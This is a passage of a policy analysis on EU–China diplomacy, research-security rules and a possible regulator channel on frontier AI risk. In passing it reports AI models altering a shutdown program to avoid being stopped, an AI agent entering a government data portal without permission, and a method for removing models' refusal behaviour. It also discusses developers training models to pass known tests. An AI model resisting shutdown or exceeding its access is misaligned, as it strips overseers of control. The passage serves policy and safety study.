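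In June 2025 the EU also refused to hold the economic and trade dialogue that normally precedes a summit. The Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade's *EU China trade tensions curtail discussions ahead of leader summit next month* attributes this to four people who spoke to the Financial Times. An EU official blamed a lack of progress in the preparatory talks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *EU-China High Level Economic and Trade Dialogue canceled*.

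The disputes over rare earths and market access were unresolved, and a dialogue with nothing to announce would have let Beijing present relations as normal before the leaders met. The Commission could express displeasure by refusing the dialogue, without putting the summit at risk.

Trade talks continued even though the EU had dropped the formal dialogue. On 19 June the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, and China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, discussed electric cars, export controls and market access by video, according to CGTN's *Chinese commerce minister, EU trade commissioner discuss EV, trade in video call* (2025).

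The refusal does not fit the idea that digital talks are always the first to be dropped, although ministers had no digital session planned that summer to drop. The climate and strategic dialogues still met in July, but Brussels Signal's *EC shelves usual pre-meeting trade talks ahead of summit with China* (2025) reported that the EU was holding back a joint climate declaration until China made stronger promises on emissions. The two sides did adopt a climate text at the summit.

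### What Beijing cancelled in June 2026

On 11 June 2026 the Financial Times' *China cancels high-level meetings with EU* reported that Chinese officials had called off two meetings in Beijing at short notice. One was the ministerial digital dialogue. The other involved Olof Skoog, deputy secretary-general of the EU's diplomatic service, who was to prepare a possible visit by its head, Kaja Kallas. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that China gave no reason.

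Neither government publicly confirmed that Beijing had cancelled. The Commission said that the meetings were "in the process of being rescheduled" and that dialogue was continuing "at multiple levels". Asked about the report, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said only that the two sides were in contact about "the relevant dialogue", according to Bermingham. People familiar with the matter also told Bermingham that the digital session would not take place on 23 June, so the postponement is well supported, but the claim that Beijing was responsible rests on the Financial Times' sources.

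In 2025, after the EU refused a meeting, China's commerce ministry stressed "close communication" at all levels. In both years the side that lost the meeting played down the loss, presumably because it still wanted the other talks.

Beijing had many reasons to be unhappy with the EU. The Financial Times lists a proposed Industrial Accelerator Act, which would keep some Chinese products out of public contracts and limit takeovers of European companies. The EU had also blocked public funding for imported inverters, which control solar installations and mostly come from China. It opened three anti-dumping investigations in June alone. The proposed changes to the Cybersecurity Act threatened Huawei, and the Commission had fined Temu two weeks earlier.

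The timing suggests a warning to EU leaders, who were due to discuss China on 18 and 19 June. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, the Commission wanted their support for using emergency tariffs more often and creating a "diversification instrument" that would force companies to rely less on Chinese suppliers. The Financial Times thought Beijing was trying to influence the meeting, and noted that both sides often cancel talks to show displeasure.

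Beijing may instead have been reacting to the digital disputes in particular. A vice-premier may not have wanted to host a commissioner for a friendly exchange on technology while Brussels was preparing to exclude Huawei. This could explain the cancellation of the digital dialogue, but not of Skoog's visit, which concerned foreign policy. General trade tension explains both cancellations better, though this is an inference because no reason was stated. Beijing may also have had an undisclosed scheduling problem.

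By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the two sides had held the postponed session or rescheduled it. They might have held a short video call without much publicity, but a ministerial visit would have been hard to miss.

There was also no sign of an EU–China summit in 2026, but the summits are no longer yearly. The last four took place in June 2020, April 2022, December 2023 and July 2025, about 20 months apart. At that pace, the next would fall around March 2027. The digital dialogue meets even less often. Its first two sessions were almost exactly three years apart, and the third would have come 33 months after the second. Missing one session therefore means years without ministerial talks on digital policy.

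### The trade talks that went ahead

Beijing was helping to set up a new channel for trade talks while it was cancelling the digital dialogue. On 9 June, two days before news of the cancellation, China's vice-minister of commerce Ling Ji met Ditte Juul Jørgensen, head of the Commission's trade department, in Brussels. They discussed how to establish the Trade and Investment Consultations, according to *China, EU discuss consultation mechanism* (Wang, 2026). Šefčovič and Wang Wentao held the first meeting on 29 June, six days after the digital ministers had been due to meet.

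They gave their officials much more work than any digital dialogue has. Besides setting up the four working groups, they agreed on a joint system for exchanging data on trade flows and gave each other lists of market-access problems. Šefčovič wanted results by October.

By late July the two sides had held more than 20 consultations, Global Times reported, citing the Chinese commerce ministry. At the October meeting, they agreed on 16 points and set dates for two more ministerial meetings, including a third full one in March 2027.

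Europe's trade deficit with China had reached about €1 billion a day, European factories needed Chinese rare earths, and Chinese exporters needed the European market. The dispute gave both governments an urgent reason to meet about trade, but not about digital policy. Cancelling the digital session also let Beijing show its displeasure with little harm to Chinese companies.

Other economic channels also continued. On 23 November, Vice-Minister of Finance Liao Min co-chaired the 17th economic and financial dialogue in Beijing, which covered macroeconomic policy and cooperation in the G20, according to People's Daily's *China, EU hold 17th economic, financial dialogue in Beijing* (2026). Fakti.bg's *China, EU reach agreement on supply chain* reports that export control officials have met at least twice under an upgraded format.

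Besides the June trade text, the EU and China issued joint statements on climate in 2021 and 2025, but the digital dialogue has produced none. The Straits Times overlooked the climate statements when it called the trade text the two sides' first joint statement since 2019.

### AI in the trade texts

The June trade statement does not mention AI. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) published it as *Joint press statement of the China-EU Trade and Investment Consultations (TIC)* (2026), and the European Commission published a nearly identical version as *Joint press statement by Commissioner Šefčovič and Minister Wang* (2026). Both score 0 on the scale from 0 to 5.

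Three days later, the Chinese ministry described the meeting differently. It said the two sides would expand cooperation in emerging sectors "including AI and green transition" (MOFCOM, 2026). It presented this as a way to balance trade "in an upward, rather than a downward, direction", meaning that Europe should sell more to China instead of buying less from it. The account scores 1 because the ministry presented AI as a business opportunity.

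In October, too, only a Chinese official's later remarks mentioned AI. China may have asked to include AI in the joint texts and been refused, or the subject may have come up only in passing. The published accounts of the consultations contain nothing about dangerous models.

The talks touch on the hardware behind AI. China wants the EU to stop blocking its purchases of machines for making advanced chips, according to *China and EU trade envoys seek ways to ease tensions*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. Developers need advanced chips to train the most capable models, so relaxing these controls could affect AI risk more than a discussion of ethics would. But the talks treat the machines as a matter of exports and national security, and trade ministers have no evident mandate to discuss what a Chinese laboratory might do with the resulting models.

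### Does the digital dialogue go first?

Two episodes support the idea that governments give up digital talks before others. In 2021 and 2022, the climate, strategic and economic dialogues met, but the digital one did not. In 2026, Beijing cancelled the digital session while it prepared new trade talks. The digital dialogue's 2023 session, the 2024 data-flow meeting and the EU's refusal in 2025 to hold the economic dialogue are evidence against the idea.

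Only three ministerial digital sessions are known to have been scheduled. Two took place and one did not, which is far too few to calculate how often disputes stop them. The gap in 2021 and 2022 is also weak evidence, because no meeting was planned for a government to cancel.

The evidence suggests that the digital dialogue can easily lapse because few people depend on its next session. The Chinese ministry says the trade consultations will bring ministers together once or twice a year, and their working groups need decisions from those ministers. Climate officials have UN conferences to prepare for. The digital dialogue has no fixed interval, and ministers have moved data exports, its most urgent commercial subject, to a separate mechanism.

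The dialogue is therefore a fragile place for talks on extreme AI risk. A quarrel over solar inverters or Huawei could stop such talks even if neither side objected to them. Neither side appears to have published an agenda for the June 2026 session, so it is impossible to say whether that happened then. The Commission may have planned to raise loss of control over AI, or only to discuss parcels and data exports.

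## Whether AI research cooperation can continue under research-security rules

European and Chinese scientists can work together even when ministers don't meet, under a treaty dating from 1998. But since 2023 the EU has closed much of its research funding to Chinese organisations, including nearly all the money for AI. Scientists can still use other funds for joint AI safety research, some of which would reveal very little sensitive knowledge, though hardly any such research seems to exist.

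### Two joint programmes, neither on AI

The 1998 agreement on science and technology set up links between universities and laboratories, according to the Jacques Delors Institute (2025), a Paris think tank. The EU and China renewed it in 2004 and most recently in 2024. The EEAS notes that the latest renewal was tacit, meaning the agreement continued because neither side ended it.

Under a 2015 arrangement, Chinese public bodies pay for Chinese participants in selected EU projects. During Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014–2020, the EU signed more than 280 grant agreements with Chinese participants. The two sides chose five fields for joint "flagship" programmes during that period: food and agriculture, sustainable cities, surface transport, aviation, and biotechnology for health and the environment.

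The EU and China have only two flagships under Horizon Europe, the programme for 2021–2027. One covers food, agriculture and "biosolutions", and the other covers climate change and biodiversity. CGTN (2025) reports that in April 2022, the month of a summit overshadowed by Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the two sides exchanged diplomatic notes on funding the climate work. *China, EU pushing ahead on joint research despite trade tensions* (Dang, 2026) reports that they have since renewed the funding until 2027.

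So the two sides left AI out of both sets of flagships. Scientists can presumably still use it as a tool, for example by training a model to recognise diseased wheat. In Global Times' *China and EU deepen intergovernmental sci-tech cooperation on climate change*, Jian Junbo of Fudan University commented on the latest renewal and called AI a promising area for deeper cooperation in the future, listing farming, finance, manufacturing and health care but not safety.

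The steering committee of officials that oversees the 1998 agreement met for the 17th time on 13 October 2026 in Beijing. Zhu Xuehua of China's science ministry and Maria Cristina Russo of the Commission's research department chaired the meeting, according to Securities Times' *中欧科技合作指导委员会第17次会议在京召开*. They reviewed the flagships and researcher exchanges, and compared research strategies. AI very likely came up in the strategy discussion, but neither the Chinese account nor the EEAS summary mentions it, so the meeting scores 0 on the scale from 0 to 5.

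### The stalled roadmap

In 2019 the EU and China agreed to write a joint roadmap for cooperation in science, technology and innovation. The Commission wanted the roadmap to set fair conditions for both sides and began the talks as part of a general shift towards more caution about China, according to Friends of Europe's *The evolving dynamics of research and innovation engagement*.

By late 2024 the EU and China had an "agreement on paper" about the conditions for research, such as open science, research ethics and the movement of researchers, but none about innovation, meaning the steps that turn research into products. Science|Business' *EU and China remain stalled on science and innovation roadmap* (2024) reports that the EU complained mainly about intellectual property, public contracts, technical standards and product approval. The EU also asked China to explain how its data security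 rules would affect cross-border data sharing.

These are largely the same complaints that fill the trade talks, and they have directly affected research. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026) justifies new limits on Chinese participants partly by the "persistent lack of progress" on the roadmap. Chinese scientists thus lost access to most EU-funded work on AI partly because China did not satisfy the EU on matters such as intellectual property. The Commission documents this connection in research policy, but whether commercial disputes also displaced AI risk in the digital dialogue can only be inferred.

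The Commission also objects on security grounds to the "undesired transfer" of intellectual property to China and to China's policy of civil–military fusion, under which civilian research serves the armed forces. Progress on public contracts would not remove these objections, so a finished roadmap might not reopen cooperation on AI research.

There is also no public sign that anyone had planned a joint EU–China project on AI safety before the ban, so it is hard to argue that the roadmap dispute ended such work. Ministers discussed research links at the September 2023 session in Beijing that also covered AI, according to Research Professional News, but no joint AI programme followed.

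### What Horizon Europe now excludes

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has a budget of about €93.5 billion. In 2023 the EU barred Chinese organisations from its "innovation actions", which are projects close to the market. In late 2025 the Commission drafted rules to exclude them from three areas of the programme (health; civil security; and digital technology, industry and space), Science|Business (2025) reported. The Commission adopted the work programme for 2026–2027 on 11 December 2025, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European Commission adopts main Horizon Europe Work Programme for 2026–2027* (2025). Since then, Chinese organisations have also been ineligible for most "research and innovation actions", which develop new knowledge or explore whether a technology is feasible (Science|Business' *Here’s how EU research participation rules are changing, starting this year*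 (2026)).

| Type of project | Can Chinese organisations take part? | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation action | No | A commercial product that monitors AI agents |
| Research on digital technology | No, unless the call makes an exception | A new way to detect deception by AI agents |
| Research on climate, food, or democracy and governance | Yes, in the listed areas | A comparison of how courts handle AI evidence |
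| Workshops and networks ("coordination and support") | Often, but a call can exclude them | Meetings to agree on what counts as an AI incident |
| Any of these, for a university under China's industry ministry | No | All of the above |

The ban on research projects applies even to a Chinese laboratory that brings its own funding, works as a subcontractor or donates equipment. The Commission can grant exceptions case by case.

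The last row covers the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close military ties that includes Beihang University in Beijing. China's industry ministry supervises these universities, and in 2015 it was one of the bodies that agreed to help fund joint research with Europe.

UKRO's *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy* explains that calls for innovation projects in critical technologies can also exclude European entities under Chinese control, such as a Chinese technology company's subsidiary in Munich. CEIAS, a Slovak think tank, reports that the draft named AI as one of the fields.

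The EU has also restricted who can join specific projects on making AI safer. The European Research Council's *List of restricted topics in the HE main 2026-2027 WP* (2026) includes SecureAI, which covers the security, privacy and robustness of AI models. Only organisations from the EU, the European Economic Area and countries associated with Horizon Europe can take part. The same restriction applies to a support action called "Towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) for healthcare".

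Caixin's *EU Shuts China Out of Science Projects* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that this exclusion will hurt Europe. The Next Web (2026) warns that large research systems could develop separately and become harder to connect. That separation could be unusually harmful in AI safety, because a European regulator can make little use of a Chinese safety result if the test behind it is unfamiliar. By contrast, Europe may prefer that Chinese researchers not have the method behind a better chip or a faster model.

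### Working together without EU money

Suppose a computer scientist in Leuven wants to work with a colleague at Tsinghua University on a test of whether AI agents shut down when ordered to. Tsinghua is under China's education ministry, not its industry ministry. Horizon Europe's digital calls are closed to the colleague, but those rules don't forbid the two from writing a paper together. They could fund their work separately with Belgian and Chinese money.

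Her university would then have to consider the Council of the EU's May 2024 recommendation on research security, which is not binding and doesn't name China. The recommendation asks governments, funders and universities to assess risks before they enter an international project, based on the field, the partner and the partner's country. The main worry is that knowledge will reach a foreign army or intelligence service. For this project, the university might ask who funds the Tsinghua laboratory, whether the laboratory also works for the military, and who will have access to the code. It might approve the project on condition that the two researchers publish everything.

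Under EU export-control law, emailing controlled technical information to China counts as an export and requires a licence from a national authority. The law exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. The control list covers some advanced chips but not AI models in general, so a shutdown test would probably need no licence. The Brussels Times reported that in October 2026 the two governments promised to exchange more information about their export-control policies, which could make such questions easier to answer.

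Her colleague must follow Chinese rules. Officials may need to clear his data before it leaves the country if it counts as "important data", a vague category that also causes problems for European carmakers. Science|Business noted that the law has made researchers less certain about international projects. China's catalogue of restricted technology exports has also covered certain AI techniques, such as personalised recommendation, since 2020. A shutdown test would probably fall outside both sets of rules, but a cautious university administrator could still delay it for months.

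None of these rules prohibits the project, but together they slow it down and deprive it of its most obvious source of European funding. A scientist who has a choice may therefore find a partner in Canada instead.

### What the publication counts measure

Counts of joint publications should help show how much cooperation there is, but two of the best known are designed around individual countries rather than the EU as a whole.

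Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 counted each AI publication from 2010 to 2021 once for every pair of countries among its authors. Papers with American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled over the period, though their growth slowed to 2.1% in 2021, the lowest rate in the series. They were about 2.5 times as common as papers from the next pair, Britain and China, so no single EU country wrote as many AI papers with China as Britain did, although the 27 together may well have written more.

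*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) covers only AI safety papers by American researchers. It counts a paper once for each foreign country represented among its co-authors and leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. China overtook Britain as the Americans' largest foreign partner in 2017 and stayed first, but a large majority of the papers had no foreign co-author.

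Neither count gives a figure for the EU and China, so neither shows whether their joint AI research is growing or shrinking. Both series also end years before the 2026 restrictions. Even a good EU–China count would show little of the restrictions' effects yet, because papers can appear a year or more after the work is done. The American figures suggest that scientists from rival countries can publish on AI safety together while their governments cooperate very little.

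### Can safety research be separated from capability research?

The argument for excluding China from AI safety research depends on what joint research would reveal. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish four dangers: joint work could make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about something other than AI (such as weak points in a power grid), or let a partner do harm directly, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

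"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that rivals can more easily work together on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure or evaluations, though it doesn't rule out cooperation on the last two. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its training used. Protocols are agreed procedures, for example a common definition of an AI incident.

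None of the paper's 22 authors lists an affiliation with a Chinese institution, so it is one side's assessment of what both could share. It also uses the United States and China as its case. The danger of helping a rival catch up is different for Europe, which has few frontier developers to protect but must worry about Chinese military uses and about its American partners' secrets.

One precedent they give is the permissive action link, a device that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The same test can apply to AI, by asking whether one side can explain a safety method without also explaining how to build a better model or a weapon.

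#### A benchmark for dangerous capabilities

Two laboratories could jointly write questions that test whether a model can help someone grow and spread a virus. They would share the questions, the answers, and the methods for getting the best performance from a model.

The answers to the tests could guide a person making a weapon, and the methods could also reveal sensitive information. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, so a technique that testers invent to measure a dangerous ability can also increase it. A good scoring method also lets a developer who wants a dangerous model track progress. Biodefence and intelligence agencies in both Europe and China would object, and so would American developers if the tests used confidential information about their models.

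In 2024 a group led by the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation, published a less sensitive test called WMDP, which measures knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The group removed sensitive material before publication, and anyone can download the rest. European and Chinese laboratories could run WMDP on the same open-weight model to check that they get similar scores. They could then keep their more dangerous questions secret and exchange only a description of the results. Each side would have to trust the other's secret questions without seeing them, but comparing WMDP scores would at least reveal careless testing.

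#### A test of resistance to shutdown

The Leuven project is a better candidate. In 2025 the American group Palisade Research gave AI models maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models altered the shutdown program so that it would not stop them, in some cases after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

To repeat such a test, the Chinese team would need the tasks, the software for the simulated computer and the scoring rules. They would not learn from these how to train a more capable model. Bucknall and colleagues likewise think that working together to evaluate systems that supervise AI avoids the main risks of evaluating models directly.

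The most serious leak would be to the developers, because a company that knows the exact test can train its model to pass it, and the model might still resist a slightly different shutdown. Safety researchers would therefore want to keep some versions secret, even from each other. Companies might object because a bad result would embarrass them, and Chinese officials might object if published scores made Chinese models look worse than American ones. A security agency would have a weak case for objecting, provided that the test ran on models that were already public and the transcripts contained nothing confidential.

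Horizon Europe's default rules would nonetheless treat this test much like the virus benchmark if both were research projects in a digital call, because the rules sort projects by subject area and type rather than by what they would reveal. Officials can apply such rules easily, without having to judge the technical details of each proposal, which few of them could do well. But the rules exclude some of the safest work along with the most dangerous.

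#### Interpretability tools

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, instead of judging it only by its answers. In a joint project they would share software, measurements of a model's internal activity, and findings about what that activity means. With a reliable tool, they might detect that a model was planning to deceive its users before it did so.

Research on how models work internally is the hardest of the three to classify. In 2024, researchers led by Andy Arditi studied 13 open chat models and found that refusals depended largely on one direction in the models' internal activity, roughly a single adjustable setting. When they removed it, the models answered harmful requests. The finding helps defenders understand why safeguards are fragile, but it also helps attackers remove them. Such research could also lead to better model designs.

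Bucknall and colleagues don't assess interpretability separately. They say people could use shared research software to improve AI, but that sharing it may add little because so much software is already available. The same probably applies to interpretability, where many tools are public. European scientists can also study the internals of DeepSeek's open-weight models without asking anyone in China, and Chinese scientists can read the results.

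The serious objections therefore concern unpublished work. A leading company would not want outsiders to see tools it has built for its own secret models, and security officials would support the company. A rule limiting joint work to public tools and open-weight models would address most of that concern, although it would not have prevented the finding about refusals.

### What joint work exists

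There appears to be no official EU–China research project on AI safety. The EEAS lists none in its overview of research cooperation, and such a project would not fit naturally under either flagship.

EU and Chinese officials in relevant roles do meet. According to the EEAS's *Agenda* (2026), a panel on technology up to 2030 at a 2026 conference in Beijing included Gabriele Bertolli of DG CONNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office, and Shi Lina of CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. CAICT has published voluntary safety commitments that 17 companies have signed. Although a panel discussion isn't research, the two organisations would have plenty to compare.

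Scientists have done more through international groups. Experts from 30 countries, including China, and from the EU and the UN contributed to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* of May 2024. The report reviewed existing research, so contributors did not have to share secrets. In September 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed research on verification. Although held in the EU, the meeting was not an EU project and could not commit anyone.

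Bucknall and colleagues argue that rivals are more likely to trust a verification method if they develop it together. They suggest doing so in public, with rewards for anyone who finds a hidden flaw. Without an exception, a European group that wanted Chinese engineers to help build such a tool would have to fund it outside Horizon Europe's digital programme.

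## Whether a dedicated EU–China channel on frontier AI risk would add anything

A small channel between regulators would probably be worth having. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce rules against Chinese developers of powerful AI models, but it has no agreed way to reach the Chinese officials who supervise those developers. None of the international forums created or proposed in 2026 would provide one. A more ambitious channel, meant to limit what developers may build or release, would add very little.

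### What a channel could do

The least demanding design is a phone line between two offices, one named by each side. Each office would answer at any hour, with an interpreter available, and the two would call each other every month to check that the line works. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes, and a monthly test call is an easy way to form one. Choosing an office would be awkward for Brussels, because the Commission's AI Office knows about models, while national agencies know more about attacks.

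Governments would find it harder to notify each other of incidents, because they can only pass on what companies tell them. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, made this point about the United States and China in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Both governments would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

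Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or financial damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital and forcing it to close. The OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government data portal would justify a call under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's.

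The EU and China both have some of the domestic rules they would need. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours. The Chinese rules would probably cover an AI agent that broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems, though officials did not write them with AI in mind.

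Comparing test methods would require technical staff, who could start with public tests and open-weight models, where little can leak. The subject is evidently not taboo. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" with China, even though American companies have far more secrets to lose than European ones.

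Open-weight models would be a more contentious topic, because some Europeans want to rely on Chinese ones. Officials could still usefully ask each other how long a developer should test a model before publishing it, whether the safeguards survive if a user retrains the model for a few hours, and whether the developer will keep a model on its own servers if it fails a test.

Agreeing on limits would be the hardest task for a dedicated channel. For example, both sides could promise to stop companies from publishing any model that can break into a well-defended network unaided. They would need a definition of "well-defended", a test that both trusted and some way to catch cheating. The EU also has few frontier developers that it could restrain in return.

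China's public position on limiting AI is unclear. In September 2026, after three American technology executives called for slower frontier development, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Guo may have objected mainly to an argument by one of the executives, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the United States. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reported that Guo called the next day for safeguards to stop AI "from getting out of control", but he did not offer to limit anything.

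### The Commission's power over Chinese developers

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including one with all its staff in China. The Commission can:

- demand documents and information from the developer;
- evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to it, including the source code;
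- ask the developer to correct a breach or reduce a serious risk, and if necessary to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it;
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

None of this requires Beijing's consent. It gives the EU a distinctive reason to be taken seriously in talks about Chinese models.

The powers have gaps, though. Some capable Chinese models fall below the computing threshold for the strictest duties, which then apply only if the Commission classifies the model individually, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Until it does, the developer of a free open-weight model is exempt from much of the paperwork, including the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance.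 And a fine is hard to collect from a company with no offices or money in Europe.

Chinese law may be a bigger obstacle. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If the Commission asked a Chinese developer for its safety-test records, the company could plausibly reply that it needed permission from Beijing, either because the law did require it or because the company wanted to stall.

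This seems to me the best argument for a channel that only the EU and China could set up. Officials could agree in advance which Chinese office decides on such requests and how quickly. Without an agreement, the Commission might fine a company for obeying Chinese law, which would turn a safety question into another trade dispute.

Article 78 of the AI Act also restricts the Commission, which can share confidential information with foreign regulators only under a confidentiality arrangement. Without one, it could tell Beijing what its staff found when they tested a model that anyone can download, but not what an American developer had reported about an unreleased model, which should reassure Washington a little.

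### Who would answer in Beijing

China has no exact equivalent of the AI Office. Several bodies do parts of its job.

| Chinese body | Main role | Best use in a channel |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates the internet and registers generative AI services before public launch | Requests about developers; action against a dangerous model |
| CNCERT, the national cyber emergency team | Handles cyberattacks and exchanges warnings with foreign teams | Incident notification |
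| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Sets industry policy and collects reports of software flaws | Standards and testing, with its research institute CAICT |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Conducts diplomacy on AI | Crises in which one side suspects a deliberate attack |
| CnAISDA | Brings together research institutions and represents China in AI safety discussions | Comparing test methods |

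The CAC is the most useful partner because it can give developers orders. It also already works with the Commission as co-chair of the data-flow mechanism. But it is China's internet censor too, and much of its work on chatbots concerns what they may say about politics. CnAISDA's experts would probably be better partners for discussing loss of control, but they can't give companies orders.

A sensible first topic would be the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Chinese authorities published on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua, it updates China's classification of AI risks and recommends technical countermeasures. AI Office staff could ask which risks the new edition added and why, without either side having to reveal secrets.

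### A dangerous model in a hospital

Suppose a developer in Chengdu publishes an open-weight model, and a cloud company in Frankfurt sells access to it. Security researchers in Delft give the model a copy of the appointment software that many European hospitals use. Within forty minutes, it finds an unknown flaw and writes a program that can lock staff out of patient records. Nobody has attacked a real hospital yet.

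Today the researchers would call the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. The centre would tell the software's maker and alert the other member states through the EU's network of national cyber teams. The maker would write a fix, and hospitals would install it over the following days or weeks. This is the most urgent work, and it doesn't depend on China.

Someone would also tell the AI Office. Its staff could download the model and repeat the test without asking anyone. The company in Frankfurt could suspend access the same day. But if the developer had no representative in the EU, the AI Office might have to email a general address in Chengdu, where it would already be evening.

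European officials would have to improvise to reach the Chinese government. The Dutch centre could contact CNCERT, which deals with attacks but not necessarily with a model that might enable one. The EU's delegation in Beijing could go to the foreign ministry and hope that it passed the message to the CAC. The Commission could try its old contacts at the industry ministry, from a technical dialogue that has not met since 2020. A reply could take days, and no Chinese body has committed to sending one.

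With a channel, the AI Office would call a named Chinese official and describe the test and its result. It would withhold the software flaw, because Chinese security services could exploit it before hospitals had repaired their systems. China also restricts what can be shared. Its 2021 rules require software makers to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days and prohibit anyone from disclosing an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker.

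The CAC could then call the developer in Chengdu and have it remove the model from download sites, warn its users and postpone the next version until someone had tested it. The CAC could also tell EU officials whether Chinese hospitals had seen similar attacks.

None of this would recall copies people had already downloaded. The channel would perhaps save a few days on this model. It would do more good on the next one, which might be better at hacking and not yet public.

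A dedicated channel would matter more if attacks began. Suppose a hospital in Lyon lost its records and French investigators traced the traffic to a server in Shenzhen. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that incidents fall into two categories, accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks, and the French would urgently want to know which this was. A Chinese official's denial would prove little, since a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it. The denial would be easier to believe if the official had the server shut down within an hour and sent over its logs.

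### What other forums offer

| Forum | EU role | China's role | Emergency contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | None | Full partner | Agreed, details unpublished |
| UN Global Dialogue | Participant | Open to it as a UN member | No |
| Finland–Norway proposal | Commission president signed | Has not signed | Asks for shared incident reporting |
| Hangzhou round table | Advisory body | Advisory body | No |

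Washington and Beijing have gone furthest. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House used "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government kept "AI". The next exchange was due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

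The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House had not said when the incident channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose. Trump's ambitions may also be modest. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that before the summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for keeping it under human control.

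Europe can't count on getting warnings through this channel. In the Lyon case, American officials might know nothing, or might know something and decide not to share it. They are also unlikely to use much of their limited influence in Beijing to help a French hospital. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that current US–China relations allow.

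The US–China agreement weakens the argument that EU–China talks on AI risk should be kept separate from trade, as their advocates usually want. Trump and Xi announced their AI channel in a package that included recommendations to ease tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, so leaders can evidently agree on both at once when they want to.

#### The UN in Geneva

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Roberto Viola, who heads the Commission department that includes the AI Office, spoke for the EU. He warned that attackers could use AI to look for weaknesses in power grids, and said that recent developments had shown the importance of "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness" (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). But he spent longer on harm to children than on frontier models, and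 did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, but that needn't rule out a bilateral one. Asked on 28 September whether the American deal marked a change in policy, Guo repeated this position and said China was also willing to talk to Washington, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Beijing would therefore find it hard to refuse talks with Brussels on principle.

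#### The Finnish and Norwegian proposal

Finland and Norway published their proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. Its signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and they want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. They don't say where any threshold should lie.

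Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) says the leaders want a "UN-backed body", which is firmer than the text of their call. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Finnish President Alexander Stubb would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN connection. It also reports that France, Italy and Poland had not signed.

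The 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The headline there miscounts them as 22 states. Leaders of eight EU countries signed, along with Ursula von der Leyen, but the United States and China are not on the list.

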